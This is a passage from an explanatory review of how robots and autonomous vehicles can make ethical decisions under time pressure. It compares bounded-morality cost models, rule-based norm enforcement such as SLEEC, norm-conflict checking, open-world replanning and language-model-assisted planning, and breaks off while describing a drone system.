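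### How many people, and how far ahead

Kanwal and colleagues give their Bounded Morality framework, with its trade-off between breadth and depth, a mathematical form. Breadth, *b*, is the number of beings or groups that the robot represents separately plus the number of direct influences between them. Depth, *H*, is the number of steps ahead that it works out. They propose a simple model of the cost:

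cost = *k*₁*b* + *k*₂*bH*ᵖ

The constants *k*₁ and *k*₂ depend on the computer, and *p* is at least 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both constants are 1 ms, *p* is 1 and the car has 130 ms. Three road users who all affect one another have three links between them, so *b* is 6 and the car can look 20 steps ahead. Ten such road users have 45 links, so *b* is 55 and the car can look only one step ahead. If a step is 0.1 s, the horizon shrinks from 2 s to 0.1 s. The model also leaves out the work of comparing different sequences of actions, which can grow exponentially.

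Kanwal and colleagues illustrate both limits with a calculation about an online network of two extremists, two moderates and a "connector" who links the groups. A moderator can sanction the extremists alone or the connector as well. When the program looks two steps ahead, sanctioning all three scores better than sanctioning only the extremists (−0.088 against −0.297). When it looks ten steps ahead, sanctioning all three scores worse (−0.715 against −0.581), because resentment spreads slowly from the connector. Too little breadth also rules out the better option, since a program that treats the extremists and the connector as one group cannot sanction only the extremists, however far ahead it looks.

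In this framework, utilitarianism means using limited computation to consider many people in moderate depth, while contractualism means examining a few people's objections in depth. Virtue ethics means acting on a learned disposition, which needs no lookahead and so suits real-time decisions. Kanwal and colleagues call these descriptions caricatures and accept that learned dispositions are sensitive to context. A car with 130 ms to decide would rely on habits learned in ordinary traffic, which may not suit an unforeseen emergency.

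The framework measures mistakes as "regret", the moral value lost compared with an agent that has unlimited resources. A robot cannot calculate its regret during an emergency, because it would need the answer it has no time to find. Engineers could estimate it afterwards by letting a slower program analyse the same scene. Bounded Morality has not been tested on a robot either. The study's only numerical test is the network calculation, which assumes that the moral values and the effects of every action are known. Engineers could test the framework in simulation with existing planners for cars. They could vary how many road users a planner considers and how far ahead it looks, keep the traffic moving while it computes, and count the injuries.

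## The view that norms should decide when time is short

In *Feats without Heroes*, Scheutz and Arnold argue that norms should guide a robot, such as a self-driving car, when it lacks the time or information for a moral calculation. With perfect information, a robot could choose the action with the highest expected utility. But the calculation has no natural end, because there is always a further consequence that might matter, and its result is only as good as the facts that go into it. Utility therefore gives the robot less guidance as time and information shrink, whereas a duty depends less on the latest sensor reading.

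In the choice between braking and swerving, suppose the engineers give the car the norm "do not steer into a vehicle that may have somebody in it". The car then brakes without having to estimate the probability that the parked car is occupied. With the earlier scores, braking is 91 points worse than swerving if that probability is 20%. But if the car estimates 20% when the true figure is 60%, acting on the estimate makes it swerve, for an expected score of −610, which is 309 points worse than braking. Following the norm gives the better expected score if the estimate is wrong in this way more than about 23% of the time. A car with data on how often its estimates were wrong could correct for that and reach the same decision by calculation, but it probably would not have such data for an unfamiliar scene.

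### Norms about actions and norms about states

Scheutz and Arnold write every norm in the same format:

C → (¬) {O, P} {α, σ}

A context C implies that an action α or a state σ is, or is not (¬), obligatory (O) or permitted (P). One of their examples is a robot in a home for elderly people. A resident is writhing in pain and asks for a painkiller a few hours before the next dose is due. The robot may not dispense medication without a physician's direct consent, and the physician has left because of a family emergency and will be away for two hours. The physician has told the robot that an early dose would do no harm, but has not authorised the robot or the nurse on duty to give one. In the format, the robot has two norms:

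- If the physician has not consented, dispensing medication is not permitted.
- If a resident is in agony, a state in which the resident has relief is obligatory.

The ban concerns an action, but the obligation concerns a state that the robot may be able to bring about in several ways, such as comforting the resident or trying to reach the physician by phone. If nothing else works, the two norms conflict, and Scheutz and Arnold suggest that relief from agony may outweigh the protocol. Engineers could add a narrower norm that permits the robot to dispense an early dose if the resident is in agony, the physician is out of reach and the dose is known to be harmless. Scheutz and Arnold leave it to a wider policy debate to decide which norms a robot should have and how to rank them.

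The case is a weak test of their claim about time. The robot has two hours, which is enough for almost any calculation, and it already has the most important medical fact, but it lacks permission to give the painkiller. A calculation of expected utility would probably favour giving it, so the norm against dispensing creates the difficulty. Another of their examples fits the claim better. A robot is repairing a road when a child runs after a ball into the path of a car that cannot stop. The robot has seconds to act. If a norm makes the child's safety obligatory, the robot does not have to compare every consequence of stepping in front of the car.

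### Why it can be rational to follow a rule

Mill had already used his comparison with the almanac to separate the standard for judging an action from the method for choosing one. The philosopher R. Eugene Bales made this distinction precise in *Act-utilitarianism* (1971). Act-utilitarianism holds that an act is right if no alternative would do more good. Its critics objected that anyone who stops to compare the benefits of saving a drowning man with those of doing something else has in effect decided to let him drown. Utilitarians replied that they could follow rules of thumb, such as "help people in danger". The critics answered that a utilitarian would still have to consider each time whether to follow the rule.

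Bales thought both sides were wrong to assume that a theory of what makes acts right also requires people to decide by estimating and comparing consequences. Somebody in a burning building who calculated the force of gravity before jumping from an upper floor would die in the flames, but nobody concludes that Newton's laws are useless. A robot's engineers can likewise use expected utility to judge which norms are good without having the robot calculate it in an emergency.

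Bales does not say which method is best, but Hooker (2020), in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, gives several reasons for choosing rules. People often do not know all their options, the possible outcomes, or how good or likely those outcomes are. They make more mistakes when they calculate in a hurry, and they tend to underestimate harms to others when they stand to benefit themselves. It is also hard to trust anybody who would break a promise whenever a private calculation favoured it. Most of this applies to robots. A car has no selfish motives, but its manufacturer may want to protect the passengers who pay for it. Other road users can also predict a car that stays in its lane more easily than one that recalculates every time.

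The standard objection is that it is irrational to follow a rule when the evidence shows that breaking it would be better. If the rule exists only to produce good consequences, keeping it when that leads to worse ones looks like "rule worship". One reply is that the evidence may be less convincing than it seems. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a norm gives the right answer in 99 emergencies out of 100. The robot has a quick check that detects 90% of the exceptions but also raises a false alarm in 10% of the ordinary cases. In 1,000 emergencies, the check detects 9 of the 10 exceptions and raises 99 false alarms, so only about 8% of its alarms are correct. Breaking the norm after an alarm would be worthwhile only if doing so prevented more than 11 times as much harm in a real exception as it caused in a false alarm.

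This reply depends on the check being poor. If it raised false alarms in only 0.1% of the ordinary cases, about 90% of its alarms would be correct, and a robot that ignored them would be hard to defend. Hooker argues instead that rules help determine what is right in the first place. On this view, called rule-consequentialism, an act is wrong if the best set of rules for everyone to adopt forbids it. Hooker bases the theory on its fit with our moral convictions rather than on an overriding aim of doing the most good, so following a rule that leads to a slightly worse outcome does not contradict it.

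Hooker's set of rules also includes an overriding rule to prevent disasters, even if that means breaking another rule. This works well for promises and lies, where disasters are rare, but it is less helpful for a car in an emergency. Somebody's life is already at risk, so the overriding rule applies every time, and if both braking and swerving could kill somebody, the car still has to compare the two disasters.

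The philosopher R. M. Hare, who lectured on *Moral Conflicts* in 1978, accepted that people need both rules and calculation. According to the online profile *R.M. Hare*, he imagined an "archangel" who reasons without human weaknesses such as partiality, and a "prole" who can only follow rule-like dispositions. Real people need both kinds of thinking, though they are not very good at the archangel's. According to the encyclopedia article *Two-level utilitarianism*, Hare thought that critical thinking, the archangel's kind, was necessary when principles conflict or when a case is so unusual that the principles may not fit it.

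An unforeseen emergency can easily meet both conditions. Hare's theory therefore supports using norms more strongly in ordinary traffic, where quick decisions usually involve familiar situations, than in an emergency with a child in the road and a fallen cable in the next lane. Engineers can do the critical thinking beforehand, when they select the norms, but only for situations they have imagined.

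### Checking norms while the robot is running

In the late 2000s, the roboticist Ronald Arkin designed an "ethical governor" for military robots, which checked each proposed attack before the robot fired. It allowed an attack only if no prohibition from the laws of war or the rules of engagement applied and at least one obligation required it. Otherwise, the robot held its fire. A self-driving car has no equally safe default, because it keeps moving if it does nothing.

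Much current work uses SLEEC rules, which cover social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms. Each rule has a default of the form "if this happens, do that", followed by "unless" clauses for exceptions. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) describes SLEEC@run.time, a program that applies such rules while the robot is operating. It monitors the situation, determines which obligations apply and passes them to the robot as tasks, which override its existing plans.

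De Sanctis and colleagues wrote nine rules for a humanoid robot that helps patients with diabetes during rehabilitation. For example, if a patient asks for food outside mealtimes, the robot explains why the patient cannot eat yet, unless the patient's blood sugar is low. In that case, it brings an approved snack and informs the nurse. The order of the clauses matters because the program considers an exception only if all the earlier ones in the same rule apply. The table shows how this works for a patient who has stopped exercising.

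| Too few repetitions? | Already encouraged? | Physical problem? | What the robot must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | yes or no | yes or no | show the next exercise after a minute |
| yes | no | yes or no | encourage the patient |
| yes | yes | no | ask on its screen how the patient wants to continue |
| yes | yes | yes | suspend the session and alert the nurse |

If a patient completes every repetition and then stops with a sprained knee, the top row applies and the robot shows the next exercise. De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order to avoid interrupting a session when the patient merely lacks motivation. They think the robot's ordinary program, not the SLEEC rules, should deal with severe physical problems.

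To test the program, they generated 750 cases with random values for the conditions in the rules, and listed the obligations that should follow in each. The program produced the expected obligations every time. This result is good evidence that the program applies the rules as written, but the test doesn't check whether the rules are good. For example, in a test case with the sprained knee, "show the next exercise" would count as correct.

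The program was also fast. On average, the robot received its obligation 76 ms after the conditions changed, and in 99% of cases it did so within 93 ms. Evaluating the rules took only 1.7 ms of the average, and passing data between the parts of the system probably took most of the rest. De Sanctis and colleagues then tried 110 artificial rule sets with up to 60 rules and 1,200 clauses. Evaluation time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses, which is far slower than the exponential growth that makes a full moral calculation intractable. A set of 40 rules with two clauses each, about the size of an existing set named Autocar, took 15 ms.

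An average of 76 ms would fit into the roughly 130 ms the car has to spare on an average run. But the tests supplied every condition in advance, while a car would first have to find out, for instance, whether anyone was in the parked car. The researchers also ran the exercise rule on a real humanoid robot, which carried out the right obligations. That prototype does not yet enforce time limits, such as "wake the patient within 5 minutes, otherwise alert the nurse".

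### When norms conflict

Norms that look sensible separately can be impossible to follow together. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, give an example from a home-care robot:

- If the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within 2 minutes.
- If somebody is on the floor, call emergency support within 4 minutes, unless the person does not agree, in which case do not call for 4 minutes.

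Suppose somebody falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds a minute later. The robot has to call by minute 3 but may not call before minute 4. Programs that search possible sequences of events can find such conflicts before the robot enters service. The engineers could then shorten the ban to one minute, so that it always ends before the deadline for the fire call. The robot could follow both rules, but it might still wait for most of a minute while the house burns. Ranking the rules is safer, and Calinescu and colleagues also let the smoke alarm override the ban during operation.

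Another check, which compares the rules with the robot's purpose, showed that the robot could never call for help for an unconscious person, because an unconscious person cannot agree to the call. The corrected rule bans calling without consent only if the person is responsive. The robot must therefore now be able to ask "Are you okay?" and recognise whether it gets an answer.

Such checks can also find missed deadlines. In one design, the robot finished its current task before responding to an emergency. If somebody fell while it was fetching ingredients for a pasta dish, it took five minutes to call for help instead of the permitted four. The checking program found this sequence in a model of the robot, so the engineers could correct the design before the fault delayed help for a real person.

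*Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes another such conflict, in which a rule protecting a user's privacy and autonomy blocks a message to a caregiver that a second rule requires. Lawyers and ethicists who help write the rules often struggle to read the error reports that these conflicts produce. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025) therefore uses a language model to explain the conflicts and help resolve them.

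Some conflicts between norms come from the situation itself, so better wording cannot remove them. In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) describes a simulated robot that delivers a parcel across a narrow bridge. If a person is in the water, the robot has a reason to attempt a rescue, and if a person is on the bridge, it has a reason not to push them off. When it can't respect both reasons, it follows a priority order learned from a "moral judge", such as a group of people with a stake in its behaviour. The judge corrects the robot after a mistake, and the robot then adds a rule or changes the order.

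Dargasz suggests that a robot that ranks rescue higher might justifiably push one person off the bridge to save another from drowning, but the person it pushes may drown too. A fixed ranking leads to the same action whether the rescue has a 90% or a 5% chance of success. Dargasz discusses this neglect of consequences and probabilities as a problem for the approach. If the ranking took both into account, the robot would be calculating expected utility again, at least when its norms conflict.

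A ranking of norms may not decide between the boy and the person in the parked car, because the norms against hitting either of them are equally important. The engineers can add a tie-breaker, such as staying in the lane. The car then decides quickly and predictably, but it will sometimes hit the boy when the parked car is empty.

### Situations that no rule mentions

A robot can follow a norm only if it recognises the context, and many contexts are vague. Assadi and Inverardi (2026), in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, discuss a care robot that opens the curtains when a patient asks. If the patient is undressed, it keeps them closed, unless the patient is also highly distressed, in which case it opens them. They turn the vague terms into numbers. In one example, a top scores 0.4, trousers or a skirt 0.5 and a dress 1, and the patient counts as dressed at 0.8 or more. A top and trousers are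 therefore enough, but a hat and any number of socks are not.

Assadi and Inverardi estimate distress from age, blood pressure, body temperature and heart rate. These are easy to measure, but exercise also raises the heart rate, so a patient who has just climbed stairs could seem more distressed than one who is frightened and sitting still. The measurements make the rule precise enough for a computer to apply, but they don't ensure that it interprets the situation correctly.

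Situations that the rules leave out altogether are harder still. De Sanctis and colleagues define the robot's behaviour as "ethics-respectful" when no rule is triggered, on the assumption that the rules are complete. They accept that this assumption can fail, and that an incomplete set may let the robot do something unacceptable. But the robot cannot distinguish acceptable behaviour from behaviour that the rules fail to cover. If the rules omit power cables, for example, the robot gets no warning of a live one in the next lane, just as it would get none from the stored table.

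Checking programs cannot fully close this gap, because they need a list of what to look for. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025), for example, can test whether a robot could obey all its rules and still do something undesirable, but only if somebody has first described the undesirable behaviour. The list also depends on who helps to write it. De Sanctis and colleagues revised their rules after interviewing four academics who had published on SLEEC rules, and one of them suggested a new rule for patients who complain of being tired. Nurses or patients might have suggested others.

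Engineers can correct the rules later. SLEEC@run.time keeps them separate from the robot's main program, so experts can add, remove or replace a rule while the robot is running. They could adapt the robot to a patient who prefers to exercise in silence, or add a rule about cables to a whole fleet of cars the day after an accident. This is much quicker than retraining or redesigning a robot. But people still have to notice the gap, write the rule and check it for conflicts, so the change comes too late for the emergency that exposed the gap. Calinescu and colleagues list adapting to norms that a robot first encounters during operation as an unsolved problem, particularly if the robot must keep the guarantees that engineers proved beforehand.

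Broader norms would leave fewer gaps. "Keep people from serious harm" applies to cables, floods and any other danger, whether or not an engineer listed it. But as with "do not harm others", the car can follow it only by predicting the effects of its actions. The same is true of Scheutz and Arnold's norms about states, since a robot that must bring about a state still has to find a way to do it. Scheutz and Arnold accept this, and want norms to complement utility rather than replace it. Other researchers have built agents that use both norms and utility while repairing a plan. With a specific norm, a robot can decide what to do in a foreseen emergency in a few milliseconds, but in an unforeseen one, a broad norm gives it only a goal, which it still has to plan how to reach.

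## The view that a robot should make a new plan when its old one fails

A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from the present state to a goal. If the goal is a broad norm such as "keep people from serious harm", the planner may find a way to act in a situation that nobody wrote a rule for. Plans can also fail halfway, for example because a door is locked. The robot must then replan, which means building a new sequence of actions during operation.

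Most planners start from a closed list of objects and goals. Engineers describe each action as a template, such as "pick up an object at a place", and the planner fills it in with every object and place on the list. Ten objects and five places make 50 specific actions to search through. Without a complete list, the planner could not identify every possible action or determine when it had tried them all. It also treats any statement not recorded as true as if it were false. If a building collapses and the planner has no injured people on its list, it treats the building as having none.

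### Looking for people nobody has listed

Scheutz argued that robots will meet things their designers did not anticipate, citing a 2010 paper on open-world planning that he co-wrote with Kartik Talamadupula and others. That paper also offers a partial remedy. In its search-and-rescue case, a human commander sends a robot down a hallway. The robot must reach the far end by a deadline, and the commander would also like to know where any injured people are, though nobody knows whether there are any. An ordinary planner counts the order "report every injured person" as already carried out because its list contains no injured people, so the robot drives past every room.

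Talamadupula and colleagues introduced the "open world quantified goal". It specifies what kind of thing might turn up, how the robot could find out, and what the robot should then do. The search works roughly like this:

1. The planner makes a plan for reaching the end of the hallway, which is compulsory.
2. When the robot's sensors detect a doorway, the planner adds the new room to its list.
3. It puts an imaginary injured person in the room and plans as if that person were there.
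4. It compares the reward for reporting the person with the cost of the detour, and checks that the robot can still meet its deadline.
5. If the detour is worthwhile, the robot enters the room and looks.
6. If it finds somebody, it reports them. If not, the planner removes the imaginary person and plans the rest of the route again.

The third step is optimistic because it assumes that every room contains an injured person. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a report is worth 100 points and a detour subtracts 20. The planner then calculates a gain of 80 points for every room. If only one room in ten contains an injured person, the true expected value is 0.1 × 100 − 20 = −10. Later planners correct for this by evaluating each action across many possible buildings, with victims in different places, and choosing the action that does best on average. This takes more computing. If an injured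 person is worth searching ten rooms for, the commander should set the reward above 200 points.

The robot can find any number of injured people this way, but only because somebody gave the planner the information that injured people might exist. It would not look for something nobody had specified, such as a live power cable.

### Ranking new plans by what they put at risk

*Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2014) describes a program that flies an unmanned aircraft using prepared plans that follow the Rules of the Air, the traffic rules for aircraft. If no prepared plan applies, or one has failed, the program requests new ones from a separate planner. The planner labels each new plan with the ethical principles it might breach, and the program chooses the plan with the least serious breaches.

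In one case, the aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up on a runway. A manned aircraft is crossing ahead, and an airport worker has strayed onto the ground to the right. The planner returns three options, with the seriousness of each possible breach ranked from 1 to 4.

| New plan | What it might hit or damage | Ranks of the breaches |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | the aircraft itself, runway lights | 1 and 2 |
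| Turn right | the aircraft itself, the airport worker | 1 and 3 |
| Continue | the manned aircraft | 4 |

The program compares the plans' most serious breaches first, so it turns left. If two plans tie, it compares their next most serious breaches. In another case, an aircraft low on fuel can land on an empty road or in a field with power lines. Either landing might damage critical infrastructure, but in the field the aircraft could also hit objects, so the program chooses the road.

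This comparison takes very little computing but, like Dargasz's fixed ranking, ignores probabilities. If the planner had missed the option of turning left, the program would turn right even if that would almost certainly hit the worker and continuing had a one-in-a-thousand chance of hitting the manned aircraft.

Dennis and colleagues used a checking program to prove that the unmanned aircraft accepts a breach only if every untried plan risks one at least as serious. They proved this for a case in which another aircraft approaches head-on. The unmanned aircraft turns right, as the rules require, but the other one keeps coming. The unmanned aircraft then turns left, the other matches the turn, and the unmanned aircraft returns to base. Each proof took 21 to 25 seconds and covered every order in which the new plans might succeed or fail.

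The proof covers the choice among plans, so it does not show that the planner will offer a good one. In these tests, the planners were simple stand-ins with answers written for each case. The engineers had therefore foreseen the circumstances that the aircraft's prepared plans did not cover.

The engineers also have to specify what counts as harm in each phase of a flight. Moving ten metres to the left may be harmless in the air but could kill somebody on the ground. The ranking of harms can also change. The general list treats damage to the aircraft as worse than damage to property, but the runway case reverses this. The program would have no ranking to use in a phase that nobody listed. Dennis and colleagues suggest that an unfamiliar place could have its own program that tells visiting aircraft what counts as harming people there, but they left this for future work.

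### Five ways to repair a rescue

Sometimes a robot can repair its plan instead of replacing it. In *Moral Rebel Agents*, Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026) tested programs that repair a plan while carrying it out. In their simulation, a user sends a rescue vehicle to fetch one of five victims on a 20-by-20 grid. The vehicle can carry two people and must reach each victim within 45 time units. An ordinary move takes one unit. Five hazard zones, each 4 by 4 cells, represent dangers such as fire or flooding.

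The five agents had the same planner but different rules for changing the plan. The baseline agent ignored both hazards and other victims. The utilitarian agent made detours to pick up other victims if this raised its utility:

U(*s*) = 100 × rescued + 50 × carrying − 100 × dead − hazard exposure − time

The deontic agent followed a norm against entering hazard zones and made no detours for other victims. If its next move would enter a zone and a better one was available, it replaced that move and kept the rest of the plan. A fourth agent combined the two approaches. It accepted a detour to victim *v* if:

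Allowed(*s*, *v*) and U(*s*′) > U(*s*)

Here *s* is the present state, *s*′ is the predicted state after picking up the victim, and "Allowed" means that the victim is not in a hazard zone. The fifth agent, which Muñoz-Avila and colleagues call "dutiful", also had to keep its commitment to the assigned victim:

Allowed(*s*, *v*) and CanStillSucceed(*s*, *v*) and U(*s*′) > U(*s*)

Each agent attempted the same 1,000 random rescues twice. In the first round, every move into a hazard cell took five extra time units. In the second, these moves took no extra time but still broke the norm. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent rescued its assigned victim.

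| Agent | With hazard delays | Without hazard delays |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.726 | 1.000 |
| Utilitarian | lowest of the five | 0.633 |
| Deontic | 0.813 | 0.811 |
| Utilitarian and deontic | relatively low | 0.507 |
| Dutiful | 0.812 | 0.811 |

When hazards caused delays, the agents that avoided hazards and kept to their task did better than the baseline because they weren't delayed. A trip of 36 moves through two hazard cells takes 46 units, which is slightly too long. When hazards caused no delays, the baseline always succeeded, since no direct trip across the grid takes more than 38 moves. The norm therefore helped the assigned victim only when breaking it also caused a delay.

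The failures of the deontic and dutiful agents probably have a different cause. The hazard zones cover up to a fifth of the grid, and both agents failed in about 19% of runs, with or without delays. In most of these failures, the victim was probably inside a hazard zone that the agent refused to enter. A norm that stops a rescue robot from getting people out of a fire needs an exception, or at least a way to weigh the danger to the vehicle against the danger to the victim.

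The utilitarian agent's poor results may be due more to how far ahead it looked than to utilitarianism. Picking up a victim five moves away adds 50 points for carrying somebody and subtracts 5 for time. If the detour causes the assigned victim to die after *s*′, the agent does not count that death. The dutiful agent checked for such deaths, at least for the assigned victim. It also rescued more people than the fourth agent, with an average of 1.540 against 1.361 when there were no hazard delays, so keeping the commitment did not reduce the number of people saved.

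Muñoz-Avila and colleagues wrote the repair rules for this domain, with explicit references to victims, hazard zones and rescues, and they point out that other domains would need their own rules. The study tests whether a robot can act before a deadline, but the simulated clock counts time spent moving and not time spent computing, so it doesn't test whether the robot can decide what to do in time.

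### Options that nobody listed

All five agents, like the car that has to brake or swerve, could choose only among actions that the engineers had given them. *Quasi-Dilemmas for Artificial Moral Agents* (Kasenberg, Sarathy and colleagues, 2018) argues that a robot should not accept such a list too quickly. It defines a moral quasi-dilemma as a situation in which every option the agent knows of breaches some moral requirement, but there may be an option it doesn't know of that breaches none.

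Their first example is the trolley problem from the cockpit of the train. The brakes have failed, and in ten seconds the train will reach a junction where you could switch it from a track with five workers to a track with one. The cockpit may contain other buttons and levers, one of which might stop the train. If you treat the choice as a dilemma from the start, somebody is certain to die, even if an emergency brake is within reach.

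A robot can look for another option in two ways. It can search through more plans, which affects its surroundings only by using up time. It can also explore physically, for example by pressing a button whose function it doesn't know, but that might make matters worse. Kasenberg and colleagues think some physical attempts, such as shouting and waving at the workers, may be obligatory because they are so unlikely to do harm. A car could likewise sound its horn while it is still comparing braking with swerving.

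A robot may need to explore because thinking alone may not settle the matter. In their second example, a military drone can stop a suicide attack that will kill twelve people, but its weapon would also kill four civilians near the attacker. Drawing the attacker away first might save everyone. The drone can find out whether this would work only by trying it, which uses time it may need for the strike.

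A robot therefore has to stop searching early enough to carry out the best option it has found. In the train case, the robot loses little by searching until just before the junction, because the switch works equally well at any moment before then. Braking a car is less effective the later it starts, so once the car needs to brake, it should search for a better option only while it is already braking.

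A robot must divide its limited time between finding options and ranking them. In the blog post *The Chidi Anagonye Problem in Machine Ethics* (2019), Kasenberg describes his own algorithm for breaching a set of norms as little as possible when they conflict. The algorithm is quick with three or four norms but can take hours with seven or eight. A robot might do more good by ranking more options less precisely, because if it misses the harmless option, it will choose a harmful one even if it ranks the others perfectly.

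Critics could reply that this asks too much, because an agent has to recognise which of countless possible actions are relevant, a notoriously difficult problem in AI. Kasenberg and colleagues accept that no algorithm will find every way out in time, and ask only that robots try to find one.

### Asking a language model what is missing

Language models can suggest objects and actions that the engineers left out. In *Enhancing Cognitive Robotics with Commonsense through LLM-Generated Preconditions and Subgoals*, Bachner and Gamliel (2025) used one to generate unstated conditions and intermediate steps, which they added to the planner's model. One such condition might be that a cupboard has to be open before the robot can put a cup in it. In simulation, their system produced more valid plans and completed more tasks than the planner alone. *SCOPE* (2026) describes an agent that chooses between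 exploring, to add objects and their properties to its model, and planning with the model it already has.

A language model can also be wrong, and a planner that accepts its suggestions as facts will build plans on its mistakes. In *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore treat each suggestion as a guess the robot has to check. They asked a home robot to bring a zero-sugar drink, without telling it where the drinks were. The language model suggested that there was one in the fridge. The robot opened the fridge, picked up a can, turned it in front of its camera and found that it was the ordinary version. The model then suggested the kitchen island, where the robot found the right can.

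The robot can also check the effects of its actions. In another test, a humanoid had to set a microwave to defrost food for 40 seconds. The language model predicted that each press of a button would add 10 seconds. After one press, the display showed that it added 5, so the planner corrected the prediction and calculated how many more presses were needed.

Planners that used only their original knowledge consistently failed in the simulated tests. Planners that checked guesses did better than those that treated them as facts, both in simulation and in a real home. One robot that did not check was supposed to put away the remote control with a red button, but it put away the first remote control it found.

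A robot can reasonably check a guess about a light switch by trying the switch, but a car cannot safely find out whether a cable is live by driving onto it. The planner is also optimistic, because it plans as if each guess is correct and makes a new plan if one turns out to be wrong. It penalizes actions that rely on unchecked guesses ten times as heavily, but it does not forbid them. If swerving is safe only when the parked car is empty, such a planner would start by assuming that it is empty. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their system may be too optimistic for decisions involving risk. It records each guess as true, false or unknown, so it cannot distinguish a 1% chance that somebody is in the parked car from a 60% chance.

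Their method also needs the instruction to mention whatever is missing from the model. "Bring a zero-sugar drink" prompts the language model to consider drinks and sugar, but a car would have no instruction to avoid the fallen cable in the next lane. A broad instruction to avoid harm might lead a language model to suggest taking the cable into account, but Xiao and colleagues did not test this. Their robot also treats every task as possible and stops only after a set number of attempts. This prevents it from mistaking a quasi-dilemma for a dilemma, but in a genuine dilemma it would waste time looking for a nonexistent way out.

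Other researchers address some of these weaknesses. *Tru-POMDP* (2025) criticises systems that combine language models with planners for generally assuming that the robot can see everything relevant and knows exactly what people want. *Constrained Natural Language Action Planning for Resilient Embodied Systems* (2025) presents a method that lets engineers set rigid limits that the language model's suggestions must stay within. Such limits could rule out a creative plan that saves one person by endangering another, but only if the engineers thought to describe that danger.

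### How much planning fits before the deadline

A robot does not always know how much time it has to plan. According to *A Formal Metareasoning Model of Concurrent Planning and Execution* (2023), each action has a latest time at which it can start, so the deadline depends on a plan the robot has not yet found. A robot cook with guests arriving at seven must start a roast by five but can start a salad at half past six, so it cannot be sure when to stop planning until it has chosen the dish.

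Many planners also have to complete a plan before the robot can begin it. Coles, Karpas and colleagues (2024), in *Planning and Acting While the Clock Ticks*, let the robot start earlier. If a truck is reversing towards a self-driving car, the car should probably move out of the way at once and plan the rest of its route afterwards. Their program estimates the chance of finding a plan in time by adding up, over every possible planning time *t*:

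P(planning takes *t*) × P(the deadline is later than *t*)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the truck will hit the car in 2.5 s. Planning the route has a 50% chance of taking 1 s, a 30% chance of taking 2 s and a 20% chance of taking 3 s. If the car waits for a complete plan, it has an 80% chance of finishing in time. If it moves forward now, it escapes the truck but has a 5% chance of ending up in a dead end, so its chance of success is 95%.

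Coles and colleagues let the robot act early only if doing so raises the estimated chance of success by more than a set threshold, because the robot may be unable to undo the action. They tried thresholds of 0.25, 0.1 and 0.025. The gain in the example is 0.15, so the car would move with either of the lower thresholds but keep planning with the highest. A high threshold is dangerous here, because the car cannot undo waiting either.

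Coles and colleagues tested the program on planning problems from a robot logistics competition, with different simulated computer speeds. Acting early helped most when the computer was slow compared with the deadline. The advantage shrank on faster computers. There, a robot may do better to finish planning first, because an early action can rule out a better plan. All the actions in these tests worked as expected, and Coles and colleagues consider the method a long way from use on real robots.

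An early action can also determine who gets help. If a rescue robot sets off towards one victim before it has finished planning, it may no longer be able to reach another. The program estimates only whether the robot will achieve its goal, so engineers would have to add an estimate of the harm that an early action might do to each person.

The time a robot has to replan can range from hours to a fraction of a second. The care robot whose physician is away for two hours can ask a language model for ideas, check them and plan again many times. In the ten seconds available in the train, the fastest model that Xu and colleagues tested could make at most two decisions, and the slowest could make none. The car has about 0.13 s left on an average run. If each evaluation takes a millisecond, it can compare about 130 short plans built from actions it already knows, but it has no time to ask a language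 model what is missing.

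## The view that fast reactions should be paired with slower reasoning

A car with 0.13 s left cannot query a language model about the boy in the road, but it could have done so a minute earlier and can do so afterwards. Two-speed designs therefore pair a fast controller, which engineers have trained or programmed in advance, with a slower reasoner. The controller acts at once, while the reasoner prepares the controller's options, corrects it as it acts or reviews the outcome. The reasoner is now usually a language model or a vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text. Several of these designs borrow from psychological theories that divide human thinking into a fast, intuitive process and a slow, deliberate one.

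### Learning from near misses

Kuipers (2018), in *How Can We Trust a Robot?*, proposed a two-speed design for robot ethics. Some moral decisions are urgent, but the situations that call for them are too varied for a short list of rules, so the robot has to learn from experience. It stores what it learns as cases with four parts:

⟨*S*, *A*, *S*′, *v*⟩

*S* is a situation, *A* is the action the robot took, *S*′ is the situation that followed, and *v* is a moral evaluation, such as "good" or "bad". In an emergency, the robot finds the stored cases most like the current situation and acts by adapting what it did in them. When it has time, it evaluates the result, for example by working out the consequences for everyone affected, and stores the episode as a new case. Even more slowly, it condenses groups of similar cases into rules.

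Kuipers gives the example of a ball that bounces into the street from between parked cars. The ball is harmless, but a good driver brakes because a child may be chasing it. Suppose a self-driving car ignores such a ball and narrowly misses the child. A review could trace the danger back to the moment the ball appeared and store "brake" as the better action. If a ball later appears one second before the boy does, the car has 1.65 s to start braking instead of 0.65 s. Kuipers expects near misses to be far more common than real dilemmas, so the car would have plenty to learn from. Its manufacturer might also be able to copy what it learned to every similar car.

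Kuipers criticised Scheutz and Arnold for paying too little attention to the world's complexity and how much a robot has to learn about it, but stored cases have a similar difficulty. A very detailed case rarely matches a new situation, while a very general one may match situations that call for different actions. An occupied parked car looks almost the same from the road as an empty one, so a self-driving car that compares scenes by appearance could retrieve the wrong case. Kuipers presented the design as a sketch and left open how a robot should measure similarity or calculate *v*.

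### A drone that keeps its options open

Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, use the slow reasoner during the emergency itself. Their system, AESOP, controls a delivery drone that may find its landing site blocked or on fire. It works as follows:

1. About ten times a second, a program lists the objects the camera can see, and a small language model converts the list into a vector, a row of numbers that represents its meaning.
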